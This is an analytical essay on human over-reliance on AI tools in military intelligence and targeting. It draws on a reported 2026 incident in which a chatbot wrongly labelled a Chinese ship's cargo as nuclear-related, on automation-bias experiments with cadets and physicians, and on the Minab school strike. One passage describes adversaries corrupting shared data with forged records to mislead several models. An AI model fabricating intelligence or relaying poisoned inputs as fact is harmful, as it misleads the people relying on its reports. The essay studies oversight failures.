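A US analyst reportedly used AI in much this way to put a wrong claim about a Chinese ship's cargo into a standard intelligence report, according to 444's *Az amerikai hadsereg majdnem háborúba keveredett Kínával* (2026), a Hungarian account of CNN's reporting. Thorne argues that an error gains unearned authority when it is repackaged as an official report. People can do this without a language model, but someone who rewrites notes by hand has to read them again and may remember the pipes.

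Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, says bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI worsens this problem by making it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the data's origins (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*).

A summary can also hide disagreement. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, an aggregator's summary of an opinion piece, recalls that President Obama's advisers gave different estimates of whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad. The writer imagines AI combining them into a probability of 63.7 per cent. Three advisers at 40, 60 and 91 per cent would produce the same average as three who all chose 63.7, although a president would probably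 want to question the first group for longer.

### When a second opinion adds nothing

A second check can make undetected errors much rarer if it is independent of the first. If two independent checks each miss 5 per cent of errors, both will miss the same error in only 0.25 per cent of cases (0.05 × 0.05), or 25 in 10,000.

If the checks are fully correlated, the second one misses exactly the errors that the first one missed, so 5 per cent of the 10,000 errors, or 500, still get through. The second check makes people more confident in the outputs without catching any more errors.

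Most pairs of checks fall somewhere in between. If each check misses a share m of errors, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent checks to 1 for identical ones. With m at 5 per cent and r at only 0.2, about 1.2 per cent of errors get past both. That is nearly five times as many as with independent checks.

A staff using language models can easily and accidentally set up checks that are likely to fail together. It might ask a second model to verify the first one's claim about the warehouse. If both models work from the same mistranslated call, the second will probably agree, even if a different company built it. If the second model also receives the first one's draft, it may repeat the draft's reasoning.

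HeadTopics summarises a warning that the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the armed services are likely to rely on the same underlying models and overlapping data. Several agencies could then reach the same conclusion because of a shared error. A president would naturally find an assessment more convincing if it came from four agencies rather than one.

An enemy could exploit this. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* notes that militaries have an incentive to combine their own intelligence with commercial and public data, which adversaries can corrupt with forged documents or synthetic images. A forged shipping record in a public database might reach several models, and a newer or more capable model would still have the same false input.

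Human reviewers can also make the same errors as the model. If an officer reads only the model's summary, her review adds almost no check for omissions. She would have to search the original reports herself to make her review more independent.

### Bias or impossible work

An analyst who has an hour to spare and access to the intercepts, but forwards the model's summary without opening them, may be showing automation bias. Training to resist that bias would not help an analyst who has 72 seconds per decision or lacks clearance to read the intercepts, because she cannot check the summary.

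An analyst may sign off on a wrong summary because they lack the time or access to check its sources, or because they wouldn't check them anyway. The signed summary looks the same in both cases, but a headquarters could tell them apart by giving some analysts more time and full access. If those analysts start opening the sources, lack of time or access was the problem.

Joshua Keating thinks the report on the Chinese ship looks like a textbook example of automation bias. The analyst may have trusted the tool too readily, been short of time, or both. Some experienced intelligence officials, including supporters of military use of AI, told CNN that AI puts pressure on analysts to produce and pass on intelligence faster, according to 444. The government also has no uniform rules for checking what the tools produce.

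Orders to use AI can make even sceptics over-rely on it. Hegseth told the whole Pentagon workforce to use AI every day and tied future funding partly to usage. An office can show how many prompts it sent much more easily than how many errors its staff prevented. If promotion depends on prompt counts, staff will spend less time catching errors.

Military leadership also drives the tempo of operations. Drinkall traces this partly to the American strategist John Boyd, who described combat decisions as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. US doctrine adopted his idea that the side that completes this cycle faster and more accurately has the advantage. Commanders can measure speed immediately but may not learn whether a decision was accurate until after the strike, so speed easily gets more attention.

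According to YJC, Anna Mysyshyn told the September hearing that an approval button does not prove that a person has effective control. The person also needs enough time and information, and the authority to say no. Keating cites +972 Magazine's description of Israeli personnel as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender. That behavior may reflect a lack of time, information or authority as much as the character of the personnel.

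*Când ajunge inteligența artificială să decidă cine moare*, an Adevărul article on AI targeting, warns that responsibility can also be spread so thinly that nobody feels fully answerable for a death. If five officers have to approve a file, each may assume that one of the others has read the intercepts. Each then acts as though the loss from a mistake were small, although the loss to the people at the target has not changed.

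### When relying on an output is right

Checking every output would slow a staff down and could get people killed. Suppose a model's summary warns of a mortar attack on a base within the hour, and checking the warning would take an hour. Even if such warnings are wrong half the time, the commander should send people to the shelters, because a false alarm wastes an hour and a real attack could kill them. A strike on the suspected mortar team is different because, if the warning is wrong, L is the irreversible death of whoever is really there. The law of war also requires attackers to take precautions to protect civilians, so a commander cannot skip them just because acting faster comes out ahead in a calculation.

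People also make mistakes without AI. In 2021, Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, cited an analysis of civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan. According to The Western Journal, the analysis attributed about half of the casualties it examined to misidentification. Work argued that AI could eventually reduce such deaths by identifying legitimate targets better than people do.

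If he is right about a particular tool, rejecting its advice leads to more mistakes. Suppose people misidentify 4 per cent of targets and the tool misidentifies 2 per cent. Over 1,000 decisions, a staff that always follows the tool makes 20 mistakes. A staff that follows it half the time, with no skill in choosing when, makes 30. The ten extra mistakes would come from algorithm aversion. But the Afghan figure shows only that people often misidentified targets. Somebody still has to test whether a given tool would have done better on those cases.

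Officers with combat experience of AI make a similar case. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads US Air Force Special Operations Command, claimed an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the Iran war. He has an interest in the success of tools his own command used, and his claim concerns machine learning in combat, which covers much more than language models. Still, if the tool did save aircraft, crews who ignored it would have been in more danger.

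In an interview carried by SecurityWeek, a Pentagon AI chief used his car to explain what he called justified confidence. He trusted its adaptive cruise control but didn't use its lane-keeping technology, which he thought was terrible. Drivers can quickly learn which features to trust because they can see the car drift, but an analyst may never find out that a summary left out a crucial report, and will then trust the model a little more.

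## What experiments show about over-reliance

Analysts may never find out that a summary left out a crucial report, so researchers cannot learn how often this happens by asking them. In an experiment, researchers can choose which advice will be wrong and count how many people accept it. No published trial of this kind appears to have tested intelligence analysts or serving officers using a language model. The closest military evidence comes from cadets who identified aircraft with help from a simulated adviser, and the best evidence about language models comes from doctors.

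### The West Point study

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. The director of a compulsory international relations course invited 529 cadets to take part, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit.

Each cadet had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. A guide showed three features to compare: wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, the cadets identified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough to work out the answer. In the five harder rounds, the researchers could hide a feature completely, so some cadets could not be certain.

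After giving a first answer, the cadet received a message from a supposed team member, either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst. The message identified the aircraft as friendly or enemy and described the adviser as either having had "extensive testing and training" or still being in testing. The cadet could then keep or change the answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random rather than using a real algorithm, and in one of the nine conditions they gave no advice.

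The comparison group was 702 members of the public who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022. To match the cadets, all were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results cover only the easier rounds with advice from the "algorithm", because respondents could check those answers against the guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
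| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not take right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted estimate: switched when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent look low partly because their denominators include trials with right advice, which made up about half of the total. Kahn and colleagues therefore also estimated the rates for wrong-advice trials alone, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. Those estimates, 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, better indicate how often wrong advice changed someone's answer.

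The 45 per cent is harder to interpret because the count behind it seems to include trials in which the adviser and the cadet agreed. Kahn and colleagues call the figure algorithm aversion and write that they counted only advice that contradicted the cadet's first answer. The "algorithm" gave advice in four of the nine conditions, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have received its advice about 524 times (236 × 5 × 4/9). Random advice would contradict the first answer in half of those trials, or about 262, but the reported total is 516.

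If so, a cadet who started with the right answer, received right advice and kept her answer would count as averse to algorithms. The size of the figure also suggests that this happened. If half of the 516 trials contained right advice, the 229 "rejections" would be almost nine in ten of those trials, which is hard to believe unless many of the cadets were already right. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often people reject good advice. The same problem would make the 8.3 and 18.2 per cent too low as measures of how often wrong advice overturns a right answer, since someone who was already wrong could not switch to the wrong answer.

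### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better calibrated, meaning that their trust matched an adviser's accuracy more closely, though they accept that they cannot prove this. The cadets did know more about AI. About 14 per cent of them answered both quiz questions about it correctly, compared with about 0.3 per cent (25 of some 9,000 people) in the whole 2022 survey. But in the statistical model that compared the two groups, neither people's background in AI nor their trust in it predicted whether they would follow wrong advice.

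The cadets were also much better at the task. They correctly identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by switching to an adviser's answer, so some of what the study counts as automation bias may have been a reasonable response to not knowing. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap between the groups, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

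It is also unclear how much of the effect was specific to machines. In the paper's main comparison, cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of trials with an "algorithm" and 6.1 per cent with a human analyst, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment may have measured how readily people take advice from anyone. The paper also gives two sets of switching rates without explaining the difference. The main comparison has cadets switching in 6.5 per cent of trials and the public in 11.6 per cent, while the summary tables have 14 and 23 per cent. In both sets, cadets switched roughly 60 per cent as often as the public.

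The design has other limits. The participants were student volunteers with nothing at stake. The two surveys were three years apart, and public discussion of AI changed a great deal in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task requires no knowledge of technology, which is true, but people's reaction to the words "AI algorithm" may still have changed.

The adviser gave a one-word identification, with no prose, sources or chance to ask a question, so the experiment did not resemble work with a language model. It also tested only errors of commission, since the cadets never had to notice that an adviser had left something out.

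The adviser also lacked a track record, which real tools have. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical study that included a randomised trial with 101 generalist physicians, gives the same warning about language models. An officer who has seen dozens of good summaries might therefore be easier to mislead than a cadet who has just encountered the "algorithm".

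### A little knowledge of AI

The public figures came from a larger experiment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They scored each person's background in AI using a short quiz and questions about what the person had heard, read and used.

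People with the least background switched their answers after 20 per cent of the AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On their account, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge know when to check.

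The curve counts all switches together, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a fall from 25 to 16 per cent could mean fewer mistakes, fewer corrections or both. A smaller analysis in the appendix separates the two for people who had done badly during practice. Among their switches from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse, the share that were improvements rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 as background in AI increased. For this group at least, knowledge seems to have helped people choose which advice to take.

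About three-quarters of respondents scored below 0.32 on a 0-to-1 scale of AI background, so the estimate for the most knowledgeable is based on a small group. The study also compared different people at one moment rather than following anyone as they learned about AI, so it cannot show that a training course would move a person along the curve.

The pattern was sharpest for familiarity, which Horowitz and Kahn measured mainly by asking how people had come across AI. Switching rose from 19 to 29 per cent with moderate familiarity, then fell to 22 per cent among the most familiar. This is a reason for some caution about getting a whole workforce to use chatbots daily, because people may become familiar with the tools long before they understand how the tools fail.

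People who were less skilled at the task also switched their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than a quarter of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. Staff officers may likewise be easiest to mislead on subjects outside their speciality.

### What senior officers say they trust

Some evidence covers experienced officers, but it concerns their opinions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine short descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. Lushenko varied nine features of the descriptions at random, including accuracy, human control and the number of civilians killed. This design, called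 a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature changes the average rating.

On a scale rescaled to 0–1, officers' trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise technologies and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and the highest level reduced trust to 0.47. Officers also trusted technologies more when international rules governed them, but which other countries had adopted them made little difference. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, "no matter how good it is."

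Lushenko thinks the results contradict claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. They show that senior officers distinguish between kinds of AI when they have time to think about them. But nobody in the survey used a tool, received a wrong answer or had to decide whether to check an answer. The survey also described military technologies operating on the ground, in the air or in space, rather than the war-room advice mentioned in the paper's title.

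A sceptical officer can still rely on a system. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve technologies they do not trust, and called this a serious problem. A questionnaire about trust would therefore not predict whether officers approve a technology.

### Doctors given wrong answers

Medicine is the best substitute for now. Like an intelligence analyst, a doctor with an unclear case has to decide what best explains incomplete and sometimes conflicting reports. Unlike most analysts, medical researchers can use cases with a known diagnosis.

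*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a study in which 46 physicians gave 736 answers to clinical questions, both unaided and with a language model. They were right 70.8 per cent of the time on their own and 82.6 per cent with the model. The "false reliance" in the title refers to cases in which physicians had the right answer but dropped it because of the model.

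*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a second trial, which tested whether wrong recommendations from a model would make physicians' diagnoses worse than error-free ones would. The physicians were already trained in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. According to its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, the trial was to use ChatGPT-4o and run from May to July 2025.

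The newsletter AI-Rx reported that physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent, while those who received wrong advice scored 14 percentage points lower and made first-choice diagnoses that were 18.3 points less accurate. AI-Rx is a secondary source, and it misleadingly attributes the fall to "AI exposure". Both groups had access to a model, but only one received advice containing errors.

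Everyone in the trial had AI training, and the results suggest that trained people remain vulnerable to over-reliance. AI-Rx also concludes that education is not the answer, but the trial cannot show that, because an untrained group might have done even worse.

Experienced specialists can be misled too, at least by a narrow system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on the standard scale for how suspicious it looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

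Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct mammogram ratings from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among the least experienced radiologists, from 81 to 25 per cent among those with moderate experience, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. All of them could check the suggestions against the mammograms on their screens.

These effects are far larger than those at West Point. One plausible reason is that the radiologists first saw the system get ten answers right. The tasks also differed, since a mammogram can fall between two categories, unlike the aircraft in the easier rounds. The review warns against applying the percentages to everyday practice. A product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would probably lose its users' trust quickly once they learned of the mistakes.

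*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which AI advice had large effects, both good and bad. Correct advice made a right decision ten times more likely, while incorrect advice made people less accurate than they were with no advice. "Ten times" presumably refers to the odds, because a probability above 10 per cent cannot increase tenfold. The review also reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to check.

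The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 2,784 people a labelling task with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. People were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. In a headquarters, the extra work might be a second login to reach the original intercepts.

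### When doctors ignored a better model

Other trials show people getting too little from a good model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave fifty physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine an hour to work through up to six written cases. According to the summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent for their reasoning and those with only conventional resources scored 74 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

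The physicians with GPT-4 therefore missed most of the available improvement. They might have read good advice and rejected it, or they might have asked poor questions and never seen good advice. Only the first would be algorithm aversion, and the overall scores cannot separate the two explanations.

Later trials were more encouraging. The review *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2025 trial in which physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. In both trials, the doctor and the model together did not automatically outperform the model alone.

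Those comparisons do not show that a headquarters should leave decisions to the model. The researchers had already written each case as a clear summary, so the model never had to collect the facts or identify missing ones. For example, a staff officer may know that a unit's reports always arrive a day late, but the prompt would not include that.

### How people read signs of reliability

The physicians in the false-reliance study could look at the sources cited with the model's answer, and they marked whether each one supported it. Their behaviour changed sharply when they judged that at least one did.

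| What the physician did | No supporting source | At least one supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's answer when it was right and their own was wrong | 34% | 77% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the model's was wrong | 92% | 35% |

A supporting source made physicians much more willing to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree 200 times, and each is right in 100 cases. On these figures, supporting sources would lead the doctor to correct 43 more errors but make 57 more new ones. The sources would reduce errors overall only if, when the two disagreed, the model was right more than about four times for every three times the doctor was.

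That calculation assumes that the sources caused the change, but the researchers did not assign them at random, and a wrong answer with a plausible source may come from a harder question. Still, the result matters for military systems that show a passage beside each claim. An officer can read the passage, decide that it supports the claim and still be wrong. For example, a report that "lorries arrived at the warehouse" seems to support the claim that rockets arrived there, unless the reader asks what the lorries were carrying.

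Explanations can also fail to prevent over-reliance. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In another study, explanations that contained errors made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis they were shown.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested advice closer to a chatbot's written reasoning. Physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases, tried again after seeing a model's answer, and tried a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The size of the effect is extremely uncertain, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio that runs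 from about 6 to more than 5,800. An unchanged diagnosis also may not show over-reliance, since the physician may have ignored the model.

The same physicians tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or poor, but this did not reliably lead them to better answers. This is another reason not to use surveys of officers' trust to predict what they will do.

The West Point experiment varied a simpler sign of reliability, how much testing the adviser was said to have had. In the paper's main comparison, cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when told the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence of justified confidence, because cadets responded to the level of testing and hardly distinguished between human and machine advisers.

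Relying more on a system described as extensively tested is sensible in general. In this experiment, though, the description was no guide to accuracy, because the advice was equally likely to be wrong either way. The result shows that a claim of extensive testing can persuade future officers, but not that they could tell a well-tested system from one merely advertised as such. In the nine-country survey, people with above-average trust in AI also responded strongly to the description, while more distrustful people paid it less attention.

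Language models express their confidence through phrases such as "almost certainly" or "the evidence is limited". These phrases would help readers if they matched the model's accuracy. Okumura cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who found that models' confidence estimates were somewhat related to accuracy but too high on especially difficult tasks. In Okumura's own experiment, the models usually dropped their caveats when a user asked for practical advice. A missing caveat may therefore reflect how the user phrased the question rather than the strength of the evidence.

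*Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident prose makes over-reliance worse, but found no study that had tested this directly. Researchers could test it by giving people the same wrong answer in different wording, perhaps as a bare label, a hesitant paragraph and a confident one, and comparing how often they accept it.

### From experiments to a headquarters

The finding most likely to carry over to military use is that people sometimes accept wrong advice even with contrary evidence in front of them. Experiments found this among cadets, doctors and radiologists, with both simulated advisers and real language models. Expertise reduced the effect in the mammogram study but did not remove it, so a headquarters should not assume that a senior reviewer will catch whatever a junior one missed. The influence of effort should also carry over, because a tired officer on a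 night shift has at least as much reason to avoid extra work as a survey volunteer.

The improvement in the doctors' overall accuracy may also carry over, but only to tasks the model does well. A headquarters could then make fewer errors in total but some new ones that its staff would have avoided on their own. Average accuracy would hide these new errors, which matter more if the model fails on rare, serious cases, such as a convoy that shows an unusual sign of carrying civilians.

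The percentages in these experiments depend on how hard the task was, how often the advice was wrong and what the participants already believed about the adviser, so they do not predict the rates in military use. The 8.3 per cent from West Point is not an estimate of how often officers will accept a chatbot's mistakes, and the mammogram results do not mean that analysts will get most cases wrong when a chatbot is wrong.

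Unlike in normal staff work, the cadets also committed to an answer before they saw any advice. An officer who opens a model's summary of 60 reports usually has no answer of her own yet, and she may not know enough about the reports to form one. If having a prior answer makes people more resistant to advice, the West Point design would understate over-reliance among officers in her position.

Most of the medical trials were also more controlled than a conversation with a chatbot. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. In a real exchange, an analyst can ask a follow-up question that exposes an error or a leading question that produces further support for it. Experiments with one fixed piece of advice cannot show which happens more often.

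A better experiment would give serving analysts and staff officers invented intercepts, images and reports about an enemy brigade. The researchers would know whether the brigade was withdrawing because they wrote the scenario. One group would work from the documents alone, while the other would also have a language model. The researchers would plant two faults in the model's first summary, a false statement and the omission of a report that changes the assessment.

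All participants could open the original documents, but doing so would use up time before a deadline. Some would have an hour and others ten minutes. The researchers would record which documents people opened and what they asked the model, then compare the judgements in the finished assessments. Including a planted omission would fill the largest gap in the existing evidence, because the cadets' task could not measure such errors.

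If each participant worked on a single case, such a trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in wrong assessments from 10 to 20 per cent. Giving everyone a dozen faulty summaries would reduce that number, but participants would soon learn to distrust the model, which would make the test less realistic. A university would find it difficult to recruit 400 analysts and officers, but the Pentagon should be able to, given how many of its staff already use AI.

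## What operational incidents show

Unlike researchers running an experiment, investigators of a real operation have to work out, often from secret records, which outputs were wrong and which ones people relied on. Journalists have reported that a chatbot's mistake led to an American military operation in 2026. They have also investigated a strike on an Iranian school that critics quickly blamed on AI. Published inquiries into two older disasters involving air-defence systems describe in more detail how crews used their systems' outputs.

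### The Chinese cargo ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) made the episode public on 18 September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with it.

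An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. Aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

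The second use of AI may not have added any new errors, but readers could no longer tell where the claim came from once it was in the standard format.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. The ship's name and the exact date are not public. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through before it circulated, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced a new interpretation.

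Accounts also differ on how the secret material reached the chatbot. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* describes the chatbot combining the two kinds of source, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* describes the analyst giving it both. If the analyst pasted secrets into a commercial chatbot, there was a security breach as well as an analytical error. If the tool searched classified databases by itself, other users of it might encounter the same fault.

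The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with catching the mistake, but omits the most important detail, which is what prompted their late check. If officials always compare a report with its sources before a boarding, this last safeguard would probably work again, but if one officer just happened to be suspicious, the next false report could get through.

One of CNN's sources gave the opinion that the episode "almost started a war", but Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* rightly cautions that the public evidence cannot establish whether a boarding would have led to a confrontation. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. The ship was held up for weeks before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. The two governments quarrelled but did not fight, though the United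 States was not then at war with Iran. The case also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake without using a chatbot.

### Official responses to the ship report

The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor disputed CNN's account. It did not respond to CNN, and a Defense Department official told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning and was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". Since the refusal to comment is a general policy, it is weak evidence of whether the account is accurate.

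Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate the ship case and the Minab strike. They also want the inspectors to find out whether other serious failures in AI-enabled targeting have gone undisclosed, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. All three hold senior posts on committees that oversee defence or intelligence, but their letter does not independently confirm the story, because it cites public reports and refers to a "potential AI-hallucination".

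All later articles about the ship depend on CNN's four sources. Those sources agree on a detailed sequence of events, which makes the basic story credible. Some also made broader claims that are harder to assess. One said that similar fabricated outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, and several thought that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. The claim about younger analysts fits the mammogram experiment, in which wrong suggestions misled the least experienced radiologists most. But these are impressions, and nobody has published figures for analysts.

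### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard facility that American forces were attacking. The Decoder reported that US investigators thought American forces were likely responsible, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by July.

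The number of deaths is uncertain. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 or more children and 14 teachers, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. The Bulgarian news site Actualno attributes the same figures as Amnesty's to the local prosecutor's office, so Amnesty's count may not be independent of the Iranian authorities. The Los Angeles Times also used an estimate of 120 children. No American inquiry has published a count. The safest statement is that the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

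The school had once been part of the military compound, and satellite images from 2013 show a single site. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 showed dozens of people apparently playing in the schoolyard, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of CNN's reporting.

An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated the database. The New York Times reported that the imagery they used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, three years after the fence went up, and its age alone would not explain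 the mistake. Someone would also have had to miss or misinterpret the fence.

In July, CNN reported that messages in the targeting system had flagged some Iranian targets because the information on them was years old and needed rechecking. A senior officer had to approve a flagged site before it could go on the strike list. Three sources said senior commanders approved some of these targets anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school, as Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* and SAN also report.

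Analysts were trying to update records on thousands of targets before the bombing began. They started with mobile targets and those that most threatened American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. Fixed sites came later and remained largely unverified, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). This order makes military sense, because a missile launcher can move in an hour and kill someone the same day. But a building's use can change, and many records were more than ten years old by the start of the war.

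When many records carry the same warning, a commander can learn little from it about which one is dangerous. The public accounts do not include the number of targets that had the warning, so outsiders cannot tell whether commanders ignored a rare warning or a routine one. In either case, commanders could have left the fixed sites off the first day's list, because an old base that was not threatening anyone could have waited for new photographs.

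Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career and that even in 2017 he struggled to find people to do it. Nobody has publicly established whether staff carried out target vetting, which is optional. Military Times reported that officials had not yet answered questions about whether a person had verified the target.

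According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, the military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but had not released the results by July. One of CNN's sources said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. In September, PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reported that officials had known within hours that American forces were responsible. It cites officials involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry, but an Iranian state outlet is a poor source for unpublished American findings.

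### Whether a language model was involved at Minab

No public evidence ties a language model to the error. The wrong information was already in a database that people had failed to update, and CNN's sources blame commanders for approving the target despite the warnings. In March, Albergotti (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, based on interviews with former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. He wrote that the compound was probably on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades.

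The Maven Smart System, which included Claude, may still have helped bring the site to someone's attention. If Claude summarised the site's record, it would probably have repeated the outdated description, but the error would have come from the record. To rule out a larger role for Claude, investigators would need to publish the history of this target, including any prompts and outputs.

The senators' letter cites public reports that an "AI-targeting platform" relied on outdated geographical data. This wording could easily lead a reader to blame Claude, but SAN also uses the term "AI-powered platform" for MARS, one of the two databases that held the old intelligence. Calling Minab an "AI failure" therefore groups databases, detectors and chatbots together, although the only faults reported so far are in the data and in people's decisions.

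Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. An internet search might have found the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. Computer vision can also compare old and new images and mark a new wall, but he explains that reviewers usually asked for such a comparison only after noticing something odd. He also thought that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. CNN's later report suggests otherwise, because the system warned that the information was old. Commanders who overrode that warning might also have overridden a second one.

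AI could still have contributed indirectly. Maven lets staff prepare strikes much faster, and commanders who can strike more targets may demand longer lists, which would leave staff less time to check each target. None of the published accounts shows that this happened at Minab. They attribute the hurry to the need to have targets ready when the war began.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system built only to detect and intercept missiles and aircraft. Its software used rules to classify radar tracks.

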